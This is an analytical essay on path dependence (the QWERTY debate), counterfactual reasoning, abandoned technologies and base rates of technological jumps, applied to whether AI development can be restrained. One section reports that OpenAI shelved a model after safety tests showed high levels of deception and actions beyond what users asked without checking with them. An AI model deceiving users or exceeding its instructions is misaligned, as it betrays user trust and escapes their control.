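| | Run 1 | Red share | Run 2 | Red share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1/2 (50%) | – | 1/2 (50%) |
| Draw 1 | red | 2/3 (67%) | blue | 1/3 (33%) |
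| Draw 2 | red | 3/4 (75%) | blue | 1/4 (25%) |
| Draw 3 | blue | 3/5 (60%) | red | 2/5 (40%) |
| Draw 4 | red | 4/6 (67%) | blue | 2/6 (33%) |

After three draws the urn holds five balls. The chance that all three draws were red is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ = ¼, and the chances of two reds, one red and no reds are also ¼ each. The pattern continues, so after 98 draws the urn is equally likely to contain any number of red balls from 1 to 99. By then another draw changes the red share by less than one percentage point. The share therefore settles, but it may do so anywhere between 0 and 100%. The colour of the first ball drawn ends up in the majority three times out of four.

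Anyone who saw only the later draws from an urn that had settled at 80% red would see a very stable majority of red balls and might look for its cause. But this simple urn does not end with one colour taking over completely, as QWERTY nearly did. To model that outcome, David relies on a generalised urn, in which a colour's lead attracts new balls more strongly than in the simple one.

The two colours are equally good, so the urn also shows that an outcome can depend on early accidents without being a mistake. An outcome that depends on early events is called *path-dependent*. HisStory Is Bunk's *In the Church of Path Dependence* (2013), a blog post hostile to David, quotes him arguing in 2000 that path dependence does not by itself imply that a market has failed. It also quotes Arthur, who still thought the important question was whether markets could lock in to something inferior.

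For keyboards, the answer depends on how much faster Dvorak is. Kay notes that three studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put its speed advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Switching is worthwhile only if the future gain exceeds the cost of the change, a condition that *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* also gives. In the government's test, typists needed about 100 hours to regain their old speed. A 5% gain would save a professional who types for 1,000 hours a year about 48 hours annually, so recovering the training time would take about two years. Someone who types for 100 hours a year would need 21 years. QWERTY could therefore survive a slightly better rival even if everyone chose sensibly.

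People learning to type for the first time have no old layout to unlearn, and almost any computer can now switch layouts. Few of them choose Dvorak, which suggests that its advantage is small. The economist Brad DeLong, whom the same blog quotes, objects that a market that works well should have found out after a century which layout is best. That is a fair complaint, but if the best layout is only a few per cent better, few people have much reason to find out which it is.

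### What makes a counterfactual credible

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin set out criteria for judging counterfactuals. A good counterfactual is specific about what changes and what follows, alters as little of the known history as possible, and is consistent with well-supported theories and statistics. It also has implications that can be tested against real-world evidence.

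The claim in popular histories that QWERTY won by accident fits the facts badly. In July 1888 Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, won a typing contest in Cincinnati on a Remington. According to these histories, QWERTY would not have become the standard if he had learned on the Caligraph, a rival machine with another layout. This changes one small, clear detail, and in Arthur's model a small event can decide the winner. But Liebowitz and Margolis searched the *New York Times* for 1888 and 1889 and found many contests and several fast typists. Thomas Osborne typed 126 words a minute on a Caligraph in Toronto in August 1888. If the Cincinnati contest had made QWERTY the standard, the rival layouts should have disappeared soon afterwards, but manufacturers were still adopting QWERTY in the early 1900s.

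More plausibly, chance could have led Remington to start with a different layout. In November 1872, while getting used to a new keyboard, Densmore wrote to his stepson that the change "makes but little or no difference", although it was better to have all the machines alike. If the people selling the typewriter cared so little about the arrangement, they could easily have settled on another one.

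The title of Kay's article claims the opposite, that QWERTY always wins. Taken literally, this fails the test of clarity because it does not specify what changes from one rerun to the next. If every rerun starts with Sholes's typebars, the counts are good evidence that he needed a layout that kept common letter pairs apart. But Galbraith and Kay concede that QWERTY was "only one of several possible embodiments" of this principle. They tried ten letter swaps that would also have avoided jams and found none that made better use of alternating hands, which helps people type faster, but they did not check every possible arrangement.

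Galbraith and Kay examined about 600 of the partners' letters and other papers and found only minor references to keyboard design. They infer that Sholes kept his principle as a trade secret. He may have, but on that theory the lack of a description in the papers supports the claim, and a letter describing the principle would have supported it too. Smithsonian Magazine reports a rival account, in which the layout developed from the advice of telegraph operators.

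Kay's study of foreign keyboards is a better test because its results could have contradicted the theory. If QWERTY was designed to keep common letter pairs apart, the German, French and Italian versions should differ from it in ways that suit those languages, and Kay finds that they do.

Another of Kay's calculations is less convincing. All seven different letters of "typewriter" are in QWERTY's top row, and David thought this let salesmen type the name quickly to impress customers. Kay put the probability of this happening by chance at about 1 in 5,000 and inferred that somebody had planned it. But Kay also argues that E and I went to the top row to prevent jams. With those two already there, the probability that the other five would also be there by chance is about 1 in 760. That is still small, but people noticed the word after seeing the row, and another word might have impressed them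 just as much.

Sholes's typewriter probably made some layout like QWERTY likely, but not QWERTY itself. Once typists had learned QWERTY, the difficulty of switching and the small advantage of rival layouts were enough to keep it in use.

### Evidence that can stand in for reruns

We can't rerun history to test whether an invention was inevitable, but we can check whether several people made it independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray). If Bell had never been born, somebody would probably still have invented a telephone at about the same time.

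But the list includes only things that people did invent. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, later compared inventions to ripe apples on a tree. If 1,000 blindfolded men each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, nobody will reach for about 368 of the apples, one man will reach for each of another 368, and two or more will reach for each of the remaining 264. A historian who listed only those 264 might conclude that somebody always picks a ripe apple, even though more than a third are still on the tree.

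The result also depends on how broadly one describes an invention. David calls Sholes the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter, so some kind of writing machine looks close to inevitable, but as far as anyone knows, QWERTY appeared only once.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts came closer to real reruns in an experiment published in 2006. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

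The songs that did best among the visitors who chose independently rarely did badly in the eight worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. A song called "Lockdown" came 26th among the independent visitors, first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the independent group's top five had about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world, compared with 10% by luck alone, so quality mattered a lot, but much of the outcome didn't depend on it. In a version that listed the songs in order of popularity, the results were even less predictable.

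By contrast, an experiment on competing platforms found that in 60 runs people "never got stuck on the inferior platform", even when it had a substantial head start (quoted in Klein, 2009, *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*). Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) names the researchers as Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who concluded that the danger of lock-in lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

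The two experiments are compatible if people can recover from a bad start when one option is clearly better, but copy others when the options are close or hard to judge. Keyboards differ by only a few per cent, so they look more like the songs. But downloading a song takes a few seconds and learning a keyboard takes weeks, so neither experiment can show how often QWERTY would have won.

### When imagining alternatives goes too far

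Where no substitute for a rerun exists, historians have to imagine the alternatives. This can correct the tendency, which Fischhoff measured, to see a known outcome as more likely than it was, but it can also overcorrect. Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001) asked experts on the Cuban missile crisis to judge the chances of a more violent ending. When the experts "unpacked" this possibility into more specific ones, such as a local or a wider war, with or without nuclear weapons, the probabilities they gave rose so much that the total for all outcomes exceeded 100%.

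Suppose an expert gives peace a 70% chance and war 30%. When asked about six kinds of war separately, the expert can imagine each one and gives each 8%. War now has a 48% chance, and the total is 118%. Scaling the probabilities down to total 100% leaves war at 41%, up from 30%, although the expert has learned no new facts. The 118% total shows that the estimates are inconsistent, but not which figure for war to trust. The original may have been too low because the expert had overlooked some routes to war, or the new one may be too high because vivid stories seem more likely than they are.

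*Bound to Happen* (Mukharji and Zeckhauser, 2019) describes research in which experts with strong ideological commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Open-minded experts are more willing to consider alternatives, but this can lead them to give too many scenarios too much probability.

### How a history acquires its inevitability

Mukharji and Zeckhauser focus mainly on *explanation bias*, which is being more certain about the causes of an event than the evidence justifies. Someone can have this bias without believing they saw the event coming.

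In three American newspapers, the number of articles that mentioned poor whites, working-class men or blue-collar men rose from 333 in the 30 days before the 2016 presidential election to 566 in the 30 days after. These groups were supposed to favour Donald Trump. Articles that mentioned three groups supposed to favour Hillary Clinton, such as suburban women, fell from 162 to 99. Yet a very small shift in votes in a few states would have made Clinton president, and reporters would then presumably have written more about suburban women. Some of the change was reasonable, because exit polls and the vote count gave reporters new information. The figures also include articles that mentioned these voters without using them to explain the result.

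Mukharji and Zeckhauser suggest that writers gain little by admitting uncertainty, while a clear story with one cause wins praise. They unintentionally tell such a story themselves when they warn that events with a single cause are extremely rare but name one exception, the O-ring failure "discovered by Richard Feynman" after the *Challenger* accident. But Thiokol's engineers had warned about the O-rings the night before the launch, and Diane Vaughan wrote a whole book to explain why the launch went ahead.

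Histories of technology tend to make the mistake of explaining winners by their quality and losers by their defects. In the 1970s, the sociologist David Bloor proposed that scholars should explain true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of cause, and in 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker applied the idea to technology. On their account, a historian can't just say that the modern bicycle replaced the high-wheeled penny-farthing because it worked better. Young men who wanted speed and danger thought the penny-farthing worked very well, so the historian also has to explain whose idea of a good bicycle prevailed.

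Both sides of the keyboard dispute break this rule. Liebowitz and Margolis infer from the failure of other layouts that they "held no real advantage", which assumes that better layouts succeed in the market. David explains QWERTY's success by circumstances but treats the Ideal keyboard as simply more sensible. A historian following the rule would ask the same questions about each layout, such as what the machine cost, how often it jammed and which schools taught it. Performance can be part of the answer if the historian measures it instead of inferring it from which layout won.

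Teachers can also show students how uncertain the outcome was at the time. In a Harvard exercise that Mukharji and Zeckhauser describe, students play British bankers in 1861 who must decide whether to buy American railway shares that would lose value in a war. Their option expires on the day the Civil War begins. The students know that the war broke out, but they discover how hard it was to predict from the newspapers of the period.

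### Whether AI will be built whatever anyone does

The common claim that advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does fails Tetlock and Belkin's first test, because "whatever anyone does" covers everything from one engineer resigning to a treaty between the United States and China. A clearer version is that if one leading company stopped, another would reach the same level of ability within a year. Independent invention makes that plausible, and anyone can check it by measuring how long companies have taken to match their competitors in the past.

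That evidence does not cover changes that affect every company at once. Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventions appeared when a society had the necessary knowledge and wanted the result. Several people invented the telephone because they lived in the same conditions, so the list suggests that removing one inventor changes little. It does not suggest that the outcome would be the same if those conditions changed. AI companies likewise share methods, chip suppliers and investors, and a law or a shortage of money could slow all of them together.

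Whether an outcome seems inevitable also depends on how broadly one describes it. AI of some kind may be like the typewriter, which dozens of people invented. The design of the systems, the date they arrive and who controls them may be more like the QWERTY layout, which could more easily have been different. Someone can think that AI surpassing humans this century would be very hard to prevent and still think that decisions made now will affect what it is like.

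Expecting an outcome can also help to produce it. David points out that a system can beat its rivals merely because buyers expect it to. Similarly, if each company builds more powerful AI because it is sure that the others will, an agreement that changed this belief could change the outcome.

None of this makes a halt likely. Someone who lists ten ways governments might stop AI is unpacking, and will probably overestimate the chance of a halt. Better evidence would come from technologies that people could have built and had reasons to want, but gave up.

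## Technologies that were abandoned or never built

Abandoned technologies are hard to find because most left few traces. An engineer who drops an idea after two meetings may leave only a memo, which a government may keep secret, while one who builds something leaves patents, customers and photographs. Historians who work from surviving records will therefore see many technologies that arrived and hardly any that people turned down.

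Suppose people abandoned 30% of the technologies they seriously considered and built the rest, and that histories describe 90% of the built technologies but only 2% of the abandoned ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, the histories would cover 630 that were built and six that were abandoned. Readers would conclude that people abandon fewer than one technology in 100, and that a useful technology is almost impossible to stop.

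Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and governance, and AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's likely effects on society, have each tried to find some of the missing cases.

### Maas's survey of delay and restraint

Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, held it back or abandoned it, and says that many still need much more investigation. He presents some of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some are only delays. The flying shuttle didn't appear until 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years, apparently because nobody had noticed so simple an improvement. In England, people didn't use mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

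Other technologies never got far. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon meant to spread radioactive material. Soviet officials cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

Maas argues that people remember failures of arms control more readily because the resulting weapons are visible, while weapons that were never built are little known. He adds that people also misread the cases they do know about. When a state gives up a promising technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked, and that otherwise the state would have raced to build it. This resembles hindsight bias, because they infer that the technology couldn't have been built from the fact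 that it wasn't.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because people whose project failed may prefer to remember having scruples. In August 1945, British intelligence secretly recorded captured German scientists discussing the news of Hiroshima. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested that Germany had no bomb because its physicists "didn't want to do it, on principle". Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of nuclear fission, replied that he did not believe that.

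Some of Maas's candidates for technological restraint may have failed for technical reasons. His list includes the nuclear-powered aircraft and DARPA's Strategic Computing, which also count as failed crash programmes. He attributes the aircraft's cancellation to cost and concern about risk, but its engineers also never solved the shielding problem. He lists Excalibur, a proposed X-ray laser for shooting down missiles, among the projects the United States gave up because of risks and treaties. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also mentions Excalibur, but not among its possible cases of ethical restraint.

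### Three temptations that people resisted

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The group has investigated three cases: geoengineering that would release particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet; human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for example to test a vaccine; and nuclear power in the countries that restricted it.

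| Case | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Ethics boards had more to fear from approving a trial than from refusing it |

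These are rough orders of magnitude. For challenge trials, AI Impacts' summary of its findings, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, mentions only "many thousands of lives".

The summary concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce those norms. Scientists are especially influential early on. Few climate researchers wrote about geoengineering until 2006, when publication in a major journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Restraint can also sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. Similarly, each doubling of nuclear capacity made new plants cheaper by a constant fraction until about 1970, when regulation and protest began to reduce the number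 of plants that companies built and learned from.

AI Impacts is mainly unsure whether anyone was tempted to pursue the technologies in its cases. Society would have gained from earlier vaccines, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned more from them. Nuclear power also fits the project's definition poorly, because Italians who voted against it in 1987 were largely worried about their own safety rather than harm to others.

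Neither Maas nor AI Impacts thinks these cases make restraint on AI likely. Maas observes that people have more easily given up technologies that take a long time to build and earn nothing until they are finished, whereas AI companies can sell each model while developing the next. AI Impacts points out that the taboo on geoengineering took hold when the field was tiny, while many researchers have already built careers in AI. Inspectors can also recognise a nuclear power station under construction, but they may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI model or updating a search engine.

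### Coding the reasons

To learn from these cases, a researcher has to *code* them, or sort them into categories by a stated rule. A technology may have been infeasible, or unprofitable for anyone able to build it. Rivalry between departments, companies or states may have blocked it, or people may have held it back out of concern about harm. Several reasons can apply at once. The main reason is the one whose removal would have changed the outcome, so coding depends on a counterfactual and raises the same difficulties as the QWERTY debate.

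| Question | Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 | Electric cars in the US after 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Was it infeasible? | No, but preparation took months | Only for long journeys |
| Was it unprofitable? | Possibly, for the companies | Increasingly, as petrol cars became cheaper |
| Did rivalry block it? | No | No clear evidence |
| Did concern about harm hold it back? | Yes | No |

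Challenge trials are a strong case of restraint. They were feasible, since AI Impacts counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018, involving 25 pathogens. They can also require far fewer participants than ordinary trials. Pfizer's ordinary trial needed more than 43,000 participants to produce 170 cases of Covid-19. When British researchers gave the virus to 34 unvaccinated volunteers in 2021, 18 became infected and none fell seriously ill.

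The ethical objection was also explicit at the time. Doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became very ill, and an ethics board would have been blamed for approving a fatal trial but not for the people who died waiting for a vaccine if it refused one. It is less certain how much time a challenge trial would have saved. The British team had to produce a suitable strain of the virus and find a safe dose, and by the time it infected anyone, several countries were already vaccinating. A challenge trial could have produced results sooner than the ordinary trials only if researchers had started preparing very early in the pandemic. Concern about harm was therefore a real reason for holding back, but AI Impacts' estimate of the resulting loss may be too high.

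Early electric cars are a much more doubtful case. In 1900 American manufacturers made more electric cars than petrol ones. Maas attributes their decline to culture, saying that buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. A reader of his survey objected that batteries were a far more plausible cause. Petrol held several hundred times as much energy per kilogram as the lead-acid batteries of the time, and its advantage was still large after accounting for the energy that engines wasted. By 1912 an electric roadster cost about $1,750, while a petrol car could cost $650.

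Another reader replied that culture and technology are hard to separate here, since people thought of electric cars as feminine partly because they made short trips and did not need cranking by hand. That is fair. Electric milk floats survived for decades in British towns, which fits the view that limited range held electric cars back. But it also fits the cultural explanation, because dairies had little reason to care whether their vehicles looked manly.

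The dispute hardly matters to anyone interested in restraint. Even if Maas is right about masculinity, customers bought something else, and nobody held electric cars back out of concern about harm. Maas reasonably lists the case as a delay, but anyone who cites his 160 candidates as evidence that people can hold back AI should leave it out.

### Why 160 cases do not give a rate

Both lists select cases by their outcome, as histories of successful inventions do, but the outcome here is restraint. AI Impacts finds possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, and then chooses a promising one to study. Nobody using this method would look into a technology that people were tempted to build and then built.

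The lists are still enough to refute the claim that people never give up a tempting technology. If each of Maas's 160 candidates had only a 5% chance of being a genuine case of restraint, independently of the others, the probability that at least one was genuine would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶⁰, or more than 99.9%. But only about eight of the 160 would be genuine, so doubts about individual cases matter a great deal when counting them.

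Even 160 genuine cases would not show how often restraint happens, because nobody knows how many comparable temptations there have been. The rate would be 16% if there were 1,000 and 0.16% if there were 100,000. That number may not have a natural limit. The economist Matt Clancy describes the exploration of possible technologies as "a bit haphazard and incomplete", so many of them may never have tempted anyone.

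Nuclear weapons are an exception because we know roughly how many programmes there were, including those that were abandoned. According to the Verfassungsblog essay, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states have the bomb today, and South Africa built six before dismantling them. That leaves 21 to 28 programmes, or 68–74% of the total, that stopped short of a weapon. This is a true rate because a programme is counted from when a state starts to consider a bomb, whatever happens later.

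The share of states that considered a nuclear bomb and decided against it depends on what counts as considering one. If a few months of discussion among ministers is enough, the count will include many states that were never close to building a bomb, and restraint will look more common. The count may also miss states that dropped the idea without anyone finding out, which would make restraint look less common. It should also record why each state stopped, because only a voluntary decision is much like a company choosing not to build a dangerous AI. Sweden chose to give up a serious programme in the 1960s amid public opposition and doubts about its cost, whereas inspectors dismantled Iraq's after it lost the 1991 Gulf War.

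A high rate of restraint may also not be enough. AI Impacts notes that someone worried about nuclear waste would think two power stations about twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If five developers decided independently and each had a 75% chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back would be 0.75⁵, or about 24%. In practice they would watch one another, which could make it more or less likely that all five would hold back.

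### GPT-6.1 Astra, abandoned or delayed

A decision by OpenAI in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to classify even a recent, well-documented case. The company scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story based on a *Wall Street Journal* report. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them.

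Astra 6.1 clearly worked, and releasing it would probably have been profitable. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that some users threatened to switch to Anthropic, and that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. Jackson also expected sceptics to call the decision a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Concern about harm is therefore the most plausible main reason for the decision. The case less clearly meets AI Impacts' definition, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI would have suffered some of the damage itself.

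OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so if the entry on the list is that particular model, it was abandoned and the decision not to release it counts as restraint. But Jackson reports that the company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). If the entry is "OpenAI's next frontier model", the decision delayed it by between two and seven weeks.

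Something similar had happened that summer, when OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra as a whole and then held back part of what it could do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company had paused some internal work on the model because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI released the model to a limited group on 3 September and reserved its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

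Whether a technology counts as abandoned also depends on when a researcher classifies it. On 1 October 2026, a researcher could reasonably have listed GPT-6.1 Astra as a frontier model that a company gave up for safety reasons, but seven weeks later would have had to add that its successor was on sale. Electric cars would have looked abandoned in 1980. Geoengineering looks like a case of restraint now, but if a single government went ahead with it, the restraint would prove to have been only a delay. Each entry therefore needs a date and a precise description of what people gave up.

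## Technology samples drawn by rule instead of from memory

Maas and AI Impacts searched for cases of restraint, so their lists cannot show how common restraint is. To estimate how often something happens, researchers need a list made for another purpose and a rule for choosing cases from it that ignores how they turned out. The studies that come closest to this are about how technologies progress, especially whether they improve steadily or in sudden jumps. This matters for AI because a sudden jump in ability would leave people little time to react.

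### Ninety suggestions of sudden progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures the size of a technological jump by how many years of normal progress it represents. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year, and a new version now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the technology is 95 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts calls a jump *large* if it is at least 100 years, so this one falls just short. It calls a jump *robust* if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

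*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) began with about ninety suggestions of sudden progress, gathered by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google for pictures of abrupt graphs. It then examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of the trends (32%). It traced these jumps to ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and the atomic bomb.

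AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps, so its 32% is not a base rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says the cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards jumps, and the group regards 32% as at best an upper limit for technologies in general.

The figure also depends on what counts as a separate trend. The Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt around 2650 BC, was a large jump in three overlapping measures of height, and the *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, was a large jump in two measures of size. The 12 trends come from nine areas, and counting areas instead of trends gives 9 out of 21, or 43%.

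Researchers also have to choose what to measure and what shape of curve to fit to the earlier trend. The first Atlantic cable, which took 16 hours to send 98 words, was an enormous advance for a 140-character message, but a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the earlier trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but 11 or 13 years ahead if it followed a steeper curve, which fits the Royal Navy's records better.

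The trends without jumps are more informative, because AI Impacts chose them in the hope of finding one. Penicillin did not cause a jump of even ten years in the decline of American deaths from syphilis. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which many histories credit with transforming the cotton industry, caused at most a moderate jump, and the data are unreliable. An invention can evidently matter a great deal without causing a large jump. The two AI trends, chess and image recognition, also contained no jump of ten years.

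### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to estimate the base rate of sudden jumps in technological progress by starting from a list that had nothing to do with them. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology and judged, mostly from the Wikipedia articles, whether each had ever jumped. He published his judgements in *Added techprior database* (2020) for others to check. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the sample), including those in aviation, printing, radar and aluminium production.

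The list's great advantage is that the Wikipedia editors probably didn't choose technologies with jumps in mind. They may still have favoured technologies that are famous or familiar to English speakers. The list also includes perpetual motion machines, which have made no progress.

Sempere's judgements are easier to dispute than AI Impacts' measurements. One of his 12 big jumps was the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible. The earliest MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than existing transistors, and the cost of computation kept falling at about the same rate after the MOSFET's invention in 1959. He warned that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's assessments.

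Fifty cases also leave a wide margin of error. Even if every judgement is right and the list is as good as a random sample, 12 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 37%.

### What each percentage is a fraction of

Sempere also estimated how many of his technologies would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. He assumed that about a third of his 12 big jumps would prove large and robust on closer study, which left four technologies out of 50, or 8%.

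Rick Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, replied by separating the steps that lead to each percentage. AI Impacts began with technologies that somebody had suggested, kept those that still looked promising after a quick check, and then collected data on them. Its 32% is the share of promising candidates that turned out to have a large, robust jump. Sempere's reading of Wikipedia resembles the quick check, so his 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that would look promising. Multiplying the two gives the share of all technologies with a large, robust jump:

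0.24 × 0.32 ≈ 8%.

Korzekwa found this reasonable but possibly too high. He then compared the two lists. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies that Sempere considered strong candidates, and found large, robust jumps in three of them, or 43%. This suggests that the 32% in the calculation is too low, but it is weak evidence, because three out of seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 75%.

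His more important point was that the categories differ in size. Sempere's list includes both robotics, a whole field, and condoms, a single product. Suppose a narrow technology has a 2% chance of ever making a large jump, and a broad field contains 30 such technologies. The chance of at least one jump in the field is then 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. A rate for fields can therefore be much higher than a rate for the technologies within them. Sempere checked his data and found big jumps in 24% of the broad categories and 24% of the narrow ones, but this is a weak test because there were only 21 broad entries and 29 narrow ones.

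The chance of a technology jumping soon is lower than these percentages, which cover jumps at any time. Sempere estimated that a technology that will eventually jump has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. If 10% of technologies jump at some point, a technology picked at random has about a 1% chance of jumping in the next decade.

### Nearly all the patents, but only 30 measured technologies

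In a much larger study, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) drew their technologies from 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 rather than from anyone's memory or an encyclopedia. They grouped patents that shared both a class in the American classification system and one in the international system, such as the two classes for internal combustion engines, and called each group a domain. They dropped pairs of classes that shared no more patents than chance would predict, and domains with fewer than 100 patents. The remaining 1,757 domains contained 97% of the patents.

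Domains improved by an estimated 19% a year on average, but more than 60% of them improved by less than 12.5%, and 82.7% by less than 25%. A minority of very fast domains raises the average well above the typical rate. The slowest domain, mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, improved by 1.9% a year. Managing computer networks improved by 229% a year, and all 20 of the fastest domains were related to software.

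But Singh and colleagues did not measure how fast the 1,757 domains improved. Reliable measurements existed for only about 30 technologies, which covered less than 15% of patents. In those, the technologies that improved fastest tended to have patents in central positions in the network of citations, where they linked many earlier inventions to many later ones. The researchers fitted a model to the 30 technologies and used it to predict the rest. Leaving out a small statistical correction, the model is

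*k* = e^(6.22*X* − 4.97),

where *k* is the yearly rate of improvement and *X* is the average centrality of a domain's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. A centrality of 0.5 gives about 16% a year, and 0.9 gives about 190%. Because *X* is in the exponent, a modest error in the fitted slope can greatly change the predictions for the most central domains.

The 30 technologies are also a non-random sample, limited to those for which people had kept good performance records over long periods, much like the large projects in Flyvbjerg's database. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that people have rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in software, so the study's fastest rates come from the field with the least direct evidence.

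The 97% figure can also mislead because it is a share of patents, not of domains. The researchers kept only 13% of the 13,142 domains that contained any patents after they resolved the overlaps. Most of the excluded domains were tiny, and many may not have been coherent technologies, but a new technology also starts with very few patents.

This study addresses a different question from the other two studies. Its model assumes that each domain improves at a steady percentage rate, so the results cannot show how often progress jumps.

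| | AI Impacts | Sempere | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Suggestions of sudden progress | Wikipedia list | US patents, 1976–2015 |
| Number of cases | 38 trends | 50 technologies | 1,757 domains |
| Basis for the result | Performance records and a researcher's judgement | One person's reading | Model fitted to 30 technologies |
| Main result | 32% had a large, robust jump | 24% had a big jump, or about 8% by AI Impacts' standard | Average improvement of 19% a year |

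AI Impacts measured its cases more carefully than the other two studies did, but chose them less fairly because it picked them for their jumps. A better design would draw a modest sample from a wide list and measure each case carefully. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), a post on an economics blog, suggests such a design: studying productivity in a random sample of the patent domains and comparing the results with the predictions.

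### How to draw a fair sample

The same approach would work for disasters, warnings or abandoned projects. It begins with a precise question, such as "How many technologies killed at least 1,000 people within 50 years of their first sale?" If the question were "How often do new technologies go badly wrong?", two people could count the same cases and get different answers. The question should also specify who experienced the change. Steamships developed gradually in Europe and America but appeared suddenly to people in Japan when an American squadron arrived in 1853.

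The researcher next chooses a sampling frame, before looking at any outcomes. A technical encyclopedia from 1930 would be a better frame than Wikipedia, because its editors could not know which technologies would later become notorious. It would probably describe airships, leaded petrol, and many pumps and looms that few people now discuss. The researcher numbers the entries, decides how to handle any that are not really technologies, and then has a computer pick 200 at random.

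One researcher then records the features that might matter, such as how quickly each technology spread, how many companies made it and whether experts objected. This researcher should use only documents written before the outcome, while a colleague records what happened. Otherwise, hindsight bias could affect which early warnings the researcher finds and how important they seem. A researcher who recognises the *Hindenburg* will still know how it ended, but most of the technologies in a random sample will be obscure.

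Two people should code every case separately. Singh and colleagues did this when they described 90 of their domains, and easily agreed on about 90% of them. That rate is reassuring for descriptions, which can differ in many ways, but it would be weaker evidence of reliability for a yes-or-no question about a rare outcome, where coders often agree by chance. If two coders each labelled 10% of technologies as disasters at random, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Agreement on 90% would be only (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 44%, of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

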